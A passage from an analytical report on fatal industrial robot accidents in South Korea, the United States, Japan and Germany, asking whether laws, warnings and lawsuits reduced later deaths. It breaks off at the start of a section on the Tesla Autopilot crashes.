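For a large manufacturer, fines of this size are small compared with the cost of stopping a production line. A prison sentence is a stronger deterrent if executives think one is likely. The Act also covers some small plants. In *2025도15060* (대법원, 2026), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Act could not apply because the factory where the accident happened had fewer than 50 regular workers.

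It is much less clear whether the Act has saved lives. Asia Economy's *253 Workers Died in Industrial Accidents in the First Half* (2026) gives the number of workers who died in the first six months of each year, counting accidents that the labour ministry investigated:

| First half of | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 320 |
| 2023 | 289 |
| 2024 | 296 |
| 2025 | 287 |
| 2026 | 253 |

The 21% fall over four years is larger than chance alone would normally produce. But the series begins in 2022, the year the Act took effect, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Most of the fall came in two steps, after 2022 and after 2025. The ministry attributes the second to preventive inspections, local governments and a message from the president about reducing accidents. No recent change to the Act would explain a sudden drop in 2026.

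Manufacturing deaths rose from 67 in the first half of 2025 to 92 in the first half of 2026, mostly because of two disasters. A factory fire in Daejeon in March killed 14 people, and an explosion at a Hanwha Aerospace plant in June killed five. Without them the total would have been 73, an increase well within ordinary variation. Over the same period, deaths of workers caught in equipment fell from 27 to 22 across all industries, which is also too small a change to mean much.

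None of these totals is enough to determine whether robot maintenance has become safer. At about 2.7 deaths a year, robots would account for one or two deaths in each half-year. Even if every factory had started to lock out its robots in 2022, the national figures would barely have changed.

### What happened after each death

After the first Goseong death, police said they would question the plant's safety managers and check for negligence. No prosecution appears to have been widely reported. Nobody may have been at fault under the law, or a case may have gone ahead without much notice. Either way, other factories would have learned little from it. The accident was famous for the robot's supposed mistake, but an account of the protection the technician should have had would have been more useful to them.

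The labour ministry has recently become stricter with companies that have the same accident twice. In June 2026 a conveyor belt at a food factory in Yongin, run by the catering company Ourhome, caught a subcontractor's worker by the neck and left the worker in cardiac arrest. Herald Business' *Similar accident at same factory killed a worker last year* describes it as the second such accident there in just over a year. *노동부, '1년 만에 끼임사고' 아워홈 기획감독 착수* (장, 2026) reports that the ministry began inspecting eight Ourhome plants eight days after the June accident. In July the ministry announced that companies with repeated accidents of the same type would face inspections as thorough as its special audits, including at their headquarters.

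After a fatal accident at an American coal mine, the risk of another at the same mine fell sharply for about two years. A single Korean case does not refute that finding, but Ourhome had the kind of warning that should have had the greatest effect. The ministry's new policy gives companies like Ourhome a stronger reason to act. It will do less to prevent robot deaths, because few factories have had one before, and the next will probably happen somewhere with no record of repeated accidents.

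On 21 September 2026, a robot that stacked products on pallets developed a fault at a factory in Goseong belonging to Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. According to the company's account in NewsTomato, two men went into the robot's working area to check it. One came out and, thinking the other had left too, pressed the reset button. The robot crushed the second man, a contractor's employee in his forties, between its arm and a pallet. 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, gives a slightly different version, in which the man had stayed behind to tidy products on the pallet.

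The labour ministry found that nobody had carried out the lockout or put up the warning sign required for such a check. It also found that the man's normal job was driving a forklift, not maintaining robots, as 최 (2026) reported in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* for the regional broadcaster KNN. This makes it harder to blame his personal traits. Somebody had let an untrained man within reach of a robot or failed to keep him out, and investigators were still trying to establish how he came to be there.

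Judging by the reports from 2023, the authorities responded faster and more forcefully this time. The ministry ordered work at the site to stop on the day the man died, four days after the accident, and began to investigate possible violations of the Act. Ottogi disclosed the death on 28 September. It said the machine would stay off until the authorities had finished their checks, and that it was giving special safety training at all its sites and drawing up measures to prevent a repeat.

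With training, the colleague who pressed the button might have looked inside first, but the plant would still depend on people looking. The corrective action to look for is physical, such as a gate that keeps the robot off while the gate is open and a reset button placed where the person pressing it can see the whole area. Ottogi SF could have both in place within months. Other South Korean factories have the same robots and legal duty, and they had the same chance to make these changes after the 2023 deaths in Jangseong and Goseong.

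## The United States: did published warnings prevent later robot deaths?

South Korean employers were already legally required to lock out robots before the recent deaths there. In the United States, a lawsuit and a published warning came first. A federal agency issued the warning in December 1984, after a worker died at a die-casting plant. The warning's recommendations were specific enough to compare with what went wrong in later deaths.

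### What the Williams lawsuit changed

After Robert Williams died at Ford's casting plant in 1979, his family sued Litton, which had designed and built the storage system, arguing that it had not installed enough safety devices around the moving arm. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million, then the largest personal injury award in Michigan's history, according to Hale (2024) in *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*. Hale says the payout later rose to $15 million, but Levin, writing for the Michigan Supreme Court, says Litton settled for less than the jury's award.

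Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, but the court ruled against Litton in 1989. Michigan's workers' compensation law protected employers from ordinary lawsuits over injuries at work, and Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. The award therefore gave robot makers a reason to add safety devices, but it gave factory owners, the only ones who could enforce lockout, little reason to do so. A manufacturer could still shift the cost to its customers if they agreed in the sales contract to repay it.

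The lawsuit did not make the death well known even among safety researchers. In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) described a death in July 1984 as the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States. They worked for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that researches workplace hazards. If its specialists had missed a record verdict from the year before, most factory managers probably had too.

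### The die-casting death and the 1984 alert

The man who died in 1984 was a 34-year-old machine operator at a company that supplied the car industry. He had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished a week-long robot course three weeks earlier. Safety rails surrounded part of the robot's working area, and opening their gate stopped the robot. But the rails left gaps of 32 and 19 inches at their ends.

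On 21 July he went in while the robot was running, probably to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, which the company had installed as a safety device to limit erratic movements of the arm. The robot kept pressing on his chest until a manager freed him, and he died five days later.

Sanderson and colleagues thought the worker's own behaviour may have been the main cause, since his training had covered this danger. But his co-workers had seen him inside the robot's area before while it was running, and had warned him. Those entries were near misses, but the plant left the gaps in the rails open until he died, then replaced the rails with a fence.

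The researchers also compared his death with four in Japan. In all five, a trained worker went in to fix a problem and bypassed a safety measure, and the robot struck him from behind and crushed him against other equipment. They suggested that future deaths might follow the same pattern.

NIOSH's 1984 alert, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots*, recommended changes to robot system design, worker training and worker supervision. NIOSH asked managers, robot designers, safety inspectors and trade journal editors to adopt the recommendations and pass them on, but it could not fine anyone who didn't.

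One recommendation was also weaker than a lockout, because supervisors could let people into the robot's work area once the robot was on "hold", powered down or running slowly. A robot on hold may start again when a colleague presses a button or a sensor clears.

### Guidance, an industry standard and general rules

OSHA passed on the alert three years later in *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987) and made some of the advice stricter. It called for a lockout procedure during repairs and accepted low railings only where the hazard was minimal and a proper barrier was not feasible. A later OSHA manual chapter, *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, describes overfamiliarity with a robot's repeated movements as the greatest problem among human errors. OSHA knew that workers could get used to the danger, but the chapter was still nonbinding guidance.

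The robot industry wrote its own standard, R15.06, in 1986 and has revised it several times. The standard is voluntary, as Mehta (2025) notes in *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*. The full 2025 edition came out on 29 October and runs to 403 pages, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Its first two parts, on robots and robot systems, grew from 162 to 374 pages and now cover cybersecurity. A third part covers what factories that use robots should do, according to A3, the industry association behind the standard.

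The United States still has no binding federal safety rule specific to robots, as OSHA's *Robotics* confirms. States that run their own safety programmes may set stricter requirements. Federal rules on machine guards and lockout apply to robots, and employers who break them can be fined or prosecuted. But the general rule on guards leaves much to interpretation, as an expert explains in Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety*. A robot-specific rule could remove some of that doubt by requiring, for example, a fence whose gate stops the robot. It would add less to the rules on repairs, when employers must already lock out the machine.

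### Forty-one deaths in 26 years

The most detailed national count is in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). The federal census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its accident descriptions for terms such as "robot" and "driverless" and checked each result by hand. The search found 41 deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 34 (83%), and 24 (59%) happened during maintenance.

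Layne thinks the search probably missed some deaths, because some descriptions were short or used other words. The total also depends heavily on what counts as a robot. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths for 1992–2015, about 50% more than the search found, over a shorter period.

The share of deaths during maintenance rose from 42% in the first 13 years to 73% in the next 13. The increase may only reflect better records, since the descriptions of the deaths also became more detailed. Some descriptions don't mention what the worker was doing, so the overall share of 59% is a minimum.

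The number of deaths barely changed, with 19 in 1992–2004 and 22 in 2005–2017. If deaths occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 37% fall to a 114% rise. Suppose that twice as many robots were at work on average in the second period. Then

deaths per robot, second period / first period = (22 / 19) / 2 = 0.58

On that assumption, the death rate per robot fell by 42%, with a range from a 69% fall to a 7% rise. If the number of robots grew somewhat more than assumed, the fall would be larger than chance alone would normally produce. Such growth is plausible, because Layne notes that yearly installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, and OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* puts US installations at more than 40,000 in 2018 alone.

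Even a lower rate of robot deaths would not show that the warnings worked. Deaths from machines of all kinds declined in the United States between 1992 and 2010, according to LexisNexis (2015), so factories may have become safer for reasons unrelated to the warnings.

### Injuries since the death count ended

Evidence from after 2017 is mostly about injuries. Employers must report severe injuries to OSHA. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 such injuries involving robots between 2015 and 2022. They called for guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or finger, and for more detailed accident reports.

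The most encouraging figures come from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims for injuries involving robots. The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the period. Claims for injuries that kept people off work for at least eight days fell by 61%, so the decline was not confined to minor injuries.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards and better technology may have helped. But they could not calculate injury rates, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the companies. Fewer factory jobs could therefore explain part of the decline. Most very large employers insure themselves and are missing from the data, which matters because 29 of the 41 deaths Layne counted happened at employers with more than 100 workers. The pandemic also closed many factories for part of 2020,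 the last year studied, although the decline was statistically clear across the whole period.

### Regina Elsea and Ajin USA

Regina Elsea was 20 and had worked for about three months at Ajin USA's plant in Cusseta, Alabama, according to Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023). A staffing agency had placed her at the plant, which made metal parts for Hyundai and Kia. On 18 June 2016 the assembly line stopped, and Elsea and three co-workers entered a robot enclosure to clear a sensor fault. A robot restarted and crushed her, and she died the next day.

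Ajin already had a written lockout procedure and knew that supervisors had not effectively enforced it for at least two years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered robot enclosures without a lockout at least five times in front of supervisors, and supervisors did so themselves twice. At a tenth of that combined rate, one eight-hour shift a day, 250 days a year, would produce about 11,000 such entries in two years. If almost all of them ended without injury, the practice would have looked safe.

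Ajin's customers Hyundai and Kia had also received a warning. In 2015 David Michaels, then head of OSHA, travelled to South Korea and told their top managers that the companies' production policies endangered workers at their suppliers. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) quotes him as saying that these workers often had to work six or seven days a week to meet production targets.

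Supervisors who walked into the enclosures themselves presumably did not expect to die there, which fits normalization of deviance. But Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule, and an OSHA official said the company had taken shortcuts to keep production going. That conduct is closer to that of the "amoral calculator", a manager who knowingly breaks a rule for profit. The two descriptions may fit different people in the company.

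The penalties took years. OSHA proposed fines of about $2.5 million in December 2016. In 2020 a court fined Ajin $500,000, the maximum for the crime, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. It also put the company on three years' probation, with weekly lockout inspections, an outside auditor and an anonymous way for workers to report hazards. In February 2023 a judge upheld most of OSHA's citations and more than $1.3 million in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023).

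Ajin's record since then is short but looks better. According to Safety Record's *JOON, LLC* (Joon is Ajin's legal name), OSHA inspected part of the plant in December 2022 and found no violations. FastDOL's *JOON, LLC*, a compilation of federal records, lists 55 violations over ten years, 51 of them from the investigation of Elsea's death. But the 2022 inspection took place during probation, and by then the plant had about 350 workers, down from 700. A clean inspection several years after the auditor left would be better evidence that Ajin had learned.

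### The 1984 advice and later accidents

State investigators found similar failures elsewhere. In Nebraska, a robotic platform crushed a worker after a light sensor was accidentally tripped. In Michigan, a moulding machine started a cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools. Layne notes that in these cases nobody had properly powered down or locked out the robots.

In 2015, a driverless forklift, a newer kind of machine, killed a worker at a water-bottling company in Washington State. The forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because something was in its way. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, explain that the worker apparently pulled a piece of plastic off its forks without pressing the emergency stop. The forklift was designed to resume once the obstruction was gone, and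 its forks came down on him.

The table compares each main recommendation in the 1984 alert with evidence from later accidents.

| 1984 recommendation | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Fence with a gate that stops the robot | OSHA cited Ajin for improper machine guarding |
| Backup sensors that detect a person | The Washington worker was outside the area the forklift's sensor covered |
| No places where the robot can trap someone | Running machinery caught or crushed 25 of the 41 people in Layne's count |
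| Finding faults from outside the robot's reach | At least 12 of the 41 died while clearing jams, cleaning sensors or troubleshooting |
| A second worker ready to stop the robot | Elsea's co-workers were inside the enclosure with her |
| Good lighting and marked floors | Little evidence either way |
| Training on the specific robot | Temporary workers in factories, who often lack safety training, made 98 of the Ohio claims |
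| No entry until the robot is on hold, powered down or slowed | Nobody with Elsea had locked out the machinery; the Washington worker had not pressed the emergency stop |
| Close supervision, because experienced workers grow complacent | Ajin's supervisors watched workers break the lockout rule and broke it themselves |

The clearest recurring failure is entering a robot's work area to fix a small fault while the machine can still move. Clearing the fault can restart the machine, as it did in Washington and may have done at Ajin. The 1984 alert did not address this hazard well, because a robot waiting for a sensor to clear can look as if it is on hold. OSHA's 1987 advice to lock out the power addressed it better.

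Other accidents may need a different remedy. ISHN's *How dangerous are robotics to workplace safety really* describes a robot that entered the area where a maintenance technician was working at a car-parts plant and fatally crushed her. A lawsuit over her death alleged that several safety mechanisms had failed. If the robot came from outside the area she was repairing, locking out only the equipment in front of her would not have protected her.

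Lockout also hinders some repairs. A specialist in A3's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* estimates that about 95% of maintenance tasks after a breakdown need the power on at some point. The estimate is rough, but the need for power helps explain why workers who know the lockout rule still break it. For these tasks, running the robot slowly is more realistic advice, provided the worker inside controls it and can stop it at once.

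### Did factories ignore the warnings?

Accidents could recur even if most factories followed the advice. If nine out of ten factories stopped their robots before every repair and the tenth never did, almost all deaths during repairs would happen at the tenth, and they would look much like the death in 1984.

The figures are consistent with the warnings having helped. Deaths stayed roughly level while robots became more common, and claims in Ohio fell by half. But every factory could have read the alert, so there is no comparison group that lacked access to it. Newer machines, the industry standard and the general decline in machine deaths could have produced the same figures.

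The evidence of learning is also stronger for equipment than for repair routines. The die-casting company had to build its fence only once, but lockout has to be repeated at every repair, and Ajin's supervisors had let it lapse even though the law required it. Another published warning would probably have changed little at Ajin, because the company already had the right procedure in writing.

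## Japan, Germany and the European Union: do binding rules work better than warnings?

Japan made robot safety a legal requirement about a year and a half before American officials published their 1984 alert. Since July 1983, Japanese employers have had to fence off working robots, stop them before repairs and train the people who go within their reach. If American workers kept dying because the alert was only advice, deaths beside running robots should have become rare in Japan. Japan's records do not show this, but they do not rule out that the rules helped.

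### From Urada's death to the 1983 rules

A robot killed Kenji Urada, 37, at Kawasaki's Akashi plant on 4 July 1981. Opening the barrier around the robot would have cut its power, but he jumped over the barrier instead. The robot's arm pressed into his back and ruptured his internal organs, according to Fujimori's *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, an account of Japan's robot rules. His co-workers did not know how to stop the machine. Officials made the death public only in December, after the local labour standards bureau finished its investigation. The bureau concluded that workers knew too little about the robots and that regulation was too weak.

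In July 1982 the Labour Ministry surveyed 190 workplaces and found six robot accidents from the previous year, including Urada's. In five of them, the robot's arm had made contact with a worker.

Kawaguchi and colleagues, at the ministry's industrial safety institute, published a fuller analysis that December. Most companies that used robots already knew the machines were dangerous, and large car makers had dealt with so many faults that their precautions were fairly thorough. But companies did not make their accidents public, and there were no safety rules for robots, so each factory relied on its own judgement. The car makers had apparently learned from experience, as the learning view predicts, but a smaller firm buying its first robot had no way to benefit from what they had learned.

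The institute also identified a danger that a worker cannot see. A robot may be motionless because somebody pressed the emergency stop, or because it is still running automatically and waiting for a signal from another machine, in which case it will move as soon as the signal arrives. One worker climbed onto a conveyor to remove a badly machined part while the robot was motionless. He probably tripped a switch, and the arm pinned him from behind. Two years later, the American alert still allowed supervisors to send people in while a robot was on "hold".

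Workers often had to go near robots because the machines were unreliable. In a 1981 trade magazine survey that Kawaguchi and colleagues cite, 29% of answers put the average time between failures at less than 100 hours. In a plant running 80 hours a week, such a robot would break down at least once every nine days on average.

The institute also reinterpreted a Swedish survey that had counted 15 accidents among about 270 robots in two and a half years. The Swedish researchers had concluded that accidents were few. Kawaguchi and colleagues divided by exposure:

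270 robots × 2.5 years / 15 accidents = 45 robot-years per accident

Power presses, the machines with the most accidents in Japan, had about one accident a year for every 50 presses. Robots therefore looked slightly more dangerous than presses, though 15 accidents in another country are weak evidence for such a close comparison.

### What the rules require

The Labour Ministry issued the new rules on 20 June 1983, and most took effect on 1 July, just under two years after Urada's death. They form a separate section of the ministry's *Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health* (1972), with matching additions to its list of jobs that need special training.

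| Situation | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| The robot is running normally | Put up a fence or enclosure, or take another measure, wherever contact could endanger a worker |
| Somebody inspects, repairs, adjusts, cleans or oils the robot within its reach | Stop the robot, lock its start switch and put up a sign |
| Somebody teaches the robot its movements from within its reach | Set rules for speed, signals and emergencies; provide a way to stop the robot at once; put a sign on the start switch |
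| A day's teaching is about to begin with the power on | Check the cables, the arm, the brakes and the emergency stop |
| A worker's job includes teaching or inspecting robots | Give classroom and practical training |

The repair rule has an exception for work that people can do only while the robot is running. The employer must then set rules for the job and make sure the worker or a supervisor can stop the robot immediately. Some repairs need the power on, but the exception also gives managers at a busy plant a reason to decide that stopping the robot is impractical. Even without the exception, the rule is weaker than a full lockout, because it requires the employer to stop the robot and lock the start switch but does not explicitly require cutting the power.

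The fence rule is flexible too. Fujimori lists the substitutes the ministry accepted, including light beams, pressure-sensitive mats and a lookout. An employer could even use a rope or chain, which would hardly have stopped a man who jumped over a barrier, as long as it put up a no-entry sign and made sure workers knew about it.

In *Labor Law*, a review of Japan's legislation from 1983, Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito wrote that the measures came "belatedly". They wanted the law to require employers to interrupt normal operation whenever anybody taught or examined a robot, except during a trial run.

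All these duties fall on the employer. Japan requires official permission to manufacture certain kinds of boilers and cranes, but not robots. In September 1983 the ministry published technical guidelines on choosing, installing and using robots, but they were only advisory.

Japan is also an imperfect test of binding rules, because when Urada died a general rule already required employers to stop machines, including the robot, for cleaning and repair. The 1983 section made that duty more specific and added a training requirement. Fujimori notes that violations of the general rule are common.

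### Deaths in Japan since the rules

Ten people died in the nine years to 1987, according to the Labour Ministry official quoted by the Associated Press. Six of them died when a robot made an unexpected movement, such as turning left instead of right. In a 1988 study, Nagamachi also counted at least ten deaths. Some of these deaths happened before the new rules, so the total cannot show whether the rules had an immediate effect.

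The next useful count is in Hoshi and Sugimoto (2015), in *A consideration of the operation of automatic production machines*, which uses ministry data for 2000–2009:

about 1978–1987: 10 deaths / 9 years = 1.1 a year

2000–2009: 23 deaths / 10 years = 2.3 a year

The yearly number doubled, but with so few deaths the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight fall to almost a fivefold rise. Robots also became more common. Kawaguchi and colleagues put the number in Japan at more than 90,000 in 1982, near the middle of the first period. Suppose that an average of 350,000 were at work in the second (a round number chosen for the example). Then

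1.1 / 90,000 = 12 deaths per million robots a year

2.3 / 350,000 = 7 deaths per million robots a year

On that assumption, the death rate per robot fell by almost half. But Japanese work in general became safer over the same decades. According to 厚生労働省, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, all workplace deaths averaged about 2,790 a year in 1978–1986 and 1,530 in 2000–2009, a fall of 45%. Robots may therefore have become safer only at about the same pace as work in general, in which case the robot rules would explain little of the improvement.

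Eighteen of the 23 workers died while fixing a fault on a live machine, three while doing maintenance and two while working normally. The 1983 rules were supposed to prevent most of these deaths, either by stopping the robot or by giving somebody the means to stop it at once. As in the United States, though, a small minority of factories could account for most of the deaths.

Hoshi and Sugimoto think that factories do not observe the rule and that lockout has not become common practice in Japan. They suggest that it is unpopular because one person who comes out late holds up the whole line. They also blame the design of production lines. Designers expect a line to run without people, so they leave no room to get out of the way and put the control panel where nobody can see who is inside. But somebody has to go in when a part sits slightly out of place and the robot's hand catches on it.

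Signal lamps can also mislead workers. International standards reserve red for emergencies and use green for normal conditions. In a 2011 survey that Hoshi and Sugimoto describe, 9.1% of factories with robots specified red, yellow or orange for a robot in automatic operation, and 9.1% specified green or blue for one at a protective stop. A worker who moved between factories could mistake a running robot for a stopped one.

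*Analysis of Fatal Accidents Caused by Industrial Machines* (Umezaki and Shimizu, 2005) describes a cycle in which people promise after a death that it will never happen again, then forget, and a similar accident follows. The paper attributes this to incomplete investigations and a failure to turn the findings into general engineering knowledge. Researchers found similar forgetting in American coal mines, but the robot rules should have been less vulnerable to it, since a rule stays in force after people forget the accident behind it. Japan's legal duty did stay in force, but many of the people who died were working on machines that nobody had stopped.

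### Working without a fence

In December 2013 Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (厚生労働省) relaxed the fence requirement for collaborative robots, explaining that the law had left it unclear whether people and robots could work side by side. An employer no longer needs a fence if it assesses the risk, acts on what it finds, concludes that contact would not endanger anyone and keeps a record. It can also rely on international standards for how a robot is designed, built and installed. South Korea's fence rule has a similar exception for robots that meet recognised standards, according to Hyundai Robotics' *Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards*.

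The assessment must consider how hard the arm can hit and whether it could trap someone. The ministry suggested leaving at least 500 millimetres between the arm and nearby structures, or ensuring that people could free a trapped worker by hand without power. Either condition might have saved Urada. But 厚生労働省's *産業用ロボットに係る労働安全衛生規則第150条の４の施行通達の一部改正に当たっての留意事項について* (2013) notes that the international limits for harmless force were still under discussion. Employers could therefore start removing fences before experts had agreed on how hard a robot may safely push a person.

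The case for calling this change normalization is weak, although loosening a standard because industry wants clarity, without new evidence about the danger, can be a sign of it. The employer still has to show that the robot is safe. The ministry did not change the repair rule, and the change it did make applies to robots in normal operation, which accounted for only two of the 23 deaths.

In June 2025 an agency worker was operating equipment on a conventional welding line at a vehicle or transport-equipment factory in the Hamamatsu area. To check the equipment, the worker leaned in between a robot that moved parts and the device that held them for welding, and the robot trapped the worker. The worker never recovered and died on 7 January 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau. The bureau's public entry is a single sentence. Another factory could learn from it that the gap was dangerous,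 but not whether there was a fence, whether the worker had received the special training or who could have stopped the robot.

The worker's employment status may matter. Hoshi and Sugimoto had warned that Japanese companies were using more short-term workers while giving less safety training. Regina Elsea, who died at Ajin's plant in Alabama, also worked for an agency. But the bureau's entry does not show that poor training contributed to the Hamamatsu death.

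### The death at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant

In the summer of 2015, a 22-year-old contractor was helping to install a robot at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany. The robot grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate, and he died in hospital, according to Silicon UK's *Industrial Robot Crushes Man To Death* (2023). File 770's *Asimov's Laws Violated* quotes a press report in which a Volkswagen spokesman said initial conclusions pointed to human error rather than a problem with the robot. He added that the robot normally worked within a confined area.

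Prosecutors considered whether to bring charges. No verdict, detailed investigation report or rule change appears to be widely known, so it is hard to say what other factories could have learned. The spokesman's statement is weak evidence about the cause, because he spoke for the plant's owner and the investigation had just begun. The confined area also did little to protect a man whose job was to install the robot inside it.

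The death attracted attention partly because such accidents are uncommon in Germany. The country had three to 15 severe robot accidents a year from 2005 to 2012, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *How does the accident in Germany affect industrial robot safety*. "Severe" covers deaths and lost limbs, so the figures do not give a death rate. The association represents the robot industry, which has an interest in describing the risk as small.

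### Binding the maker of the machine

Japan's ordinance regulates how factories use robots after buying them, while European Union law also regulates robots before they can be sold. Under the Machinery Directive of 2006, the manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, remove those it can through design, guard against the rest and tell the buyer which dangers remain. The manufacturer then declares that the machine complies and attaches the CE mark. For most machines, nobody outside the company has to check that declaration before the sale. Separately, employers must keep the equipment safe and train the people who use it.

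Two of the directive's requirements address the kind of accident that killed workers in South Korea. The machine must have a way to cut off all its energy, with a lock if reconnecting it could endanger somebody. The person who starts it must also be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the controls must block the start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it moves. A reset button that lets a worker restart a robot without seeing his colleague would be hard to justify under the second requirement.

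The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive in January 2027 and applies directly in every member state. It adds requirements to protect software that affects safety from tampering. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, which matters in factories that rebuild their lines every few years. The regulation covers machines sold from January 2027, so it will do little for people who work with older robots.

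Binding robot makers has a clear advantage because one design change reaches every buyer, including small factories that have never heard of an accident. But makers do not control some hazards, such as what the buyer places next to the robot. EU law addresses this by generally treating the company that assembles a complete production line as its manufacturer.

Japan has moved in the same direction without making it compulsory. Its law says manufacturers should try to prevent accidents. Guidelines from 2001, which the ministry rewrote in 2007, ask them to reduce risks first and then tell the buyer about any that remain. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues found in *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (2012) that Japan's industrial standards and its safety ordinance required different technical protection. They proposed requiring manufacturers or the companies that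 assemble robot systems to disclose the remaining risks.

The Japanese deaths give some support to the European approach, since badly designed production lines put workers in danger and an employer may be unable to fix them cheaply after installation. Showing that EU law works better would require records of robot deaths in Europe before and after it took effect, and the German figures are not detailed enough for that.

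### Comparing the four

The table shows how each place responded. It gives deaths per year because reliable robot numbers for the same periods are mostly missing. The exception is the first Japanese figure, which is rough.

| | Japan | South Korea | United States | Germany and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First widely reported death | Urada, 1981 | Goseong, 2023, though 29 people had died in 2011–2020 | Williams, 1979 | Baunatal, 2015 |
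| Time to official response | One year to a survey; two to new rules | Rules already in force | Nearly six years to the NIOSH alert, which came five months after the 1984 death | EU machinery law already in force; no known rule change afterwards |
| Is it binding? | Yes | Yes | Robot guidance is not; general guarding and lockout rules are | Yes |
| Whom does it bind? | Employers | Employers and, since 2022, senior managers | Employers | Manufacturers and employers |
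| Are investigations published? | Short summaries | Summaries of several deaths together | Some detailed reports | No detailed report widely known for Baunatal |
| Later deaths | 1.1 a year to 1987, or about 12 per million robots; 2.3 a year in 2000–2009 | 2.7 a year from January 2020 to August 2023 | 1.6 a year in 1992–2017 | Three to 15 severe accidents a year in 2005–2012, including lost limbs |

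American death counts vary so much that they could reverse the table's order, in which the United States appears to do best with the weakest robot rules. According to A3, a search of OSHA incident reports found 27 deaths between 1984 and 2013, or 0.9 a year. The earlier NIOSH count comes to 2.5 a year, higher than Japan's figure for the 2000s. Differences in record-keeping within one country are therefore as large as the differences between countries.

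Even perfect counts would not isolate the effect of the law. A country whose robots mostly weld car bodies has different dangers from one whose robots stack boxes, and newer robots may break down less often. Inspectors also differ in how often they visit and what they look for, so a strict rule that nobody checks may achieve less than a general one that inspectors enforce. Governments tend to write rules when robots are spreading quickly, so deaths can rise after a new rule even if it prevents some.

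Random inspections like California's, limited to factories with robots, would be a better test. Without that test, Japan's record shows only that making the right procedure compulsory did not ensure that people followed it. The law may still have prevented deaths.

One accident pattern appears in all four places. A worker goes within reach of a robot that can still move to check, fix, clean or install something, and the robot crushes the worker against something solid, such as a conveyor belt or another machine.

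Most rules focus on keeping people away from the robot arm or stopping it before they enter. But where the arm could trap a worker against a solid object, a factory can remove that danger permanently by moving the object. In Japan, the 500-millimetre gap matters mainly when an employer wants to operate without a fence. Requiring the gap inside fences too, wherever the work allows it, would give some protection to workers who enter without stopping the robot.

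## Driver assistance, robotaxis and the Boeing 737 MAX: was the first crash's lesson applied before the second?

Factories have to fence off their robots one plant at a time, but a single software fix can correct every car or aircraft of the same type, and a regulator can ground a whole fleet. If factories repeat accidents mainly because fixes spread slowly, companies whose vehicles share software should repeat them less often.

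When two similar crashes occur, investigators can check whether the first one's lesson was applied by asking what the company and the regulator did in between. But such pairs cannot show how often organizations learn, because they exclude cases where the lesson prevented a second crash. Some robotaxi companies corrected a fault after one serious crash, so they are a useful comparison.

### Two Teslas and two crossing trucks

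On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, 40, was travelling on a highway near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steered the car and kept its distance from traffic ahead, while the driver was supposed to watch the road. A truck turned left across Brown's path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed him.

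The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, also found that Autopilot's design had let Brown stop paying attention for long periods. The board can recommend changes but not order them. In September 2017 it asked Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo to prevent their systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for, and to find a better way of checking that drivers were paying attention.

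Tesla had already changed Autopilot by then. An update in September 2016 made the system rely more on radar and locked drivers out of it for the rest of a trip if they kept ignoring warnings. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the update would very likely have prevented Brown's death. But Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, according to CFJC Today's *Investigators cite Tesla Autopilot limits in fatal crash*. NHTSA, which can order recalls, had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

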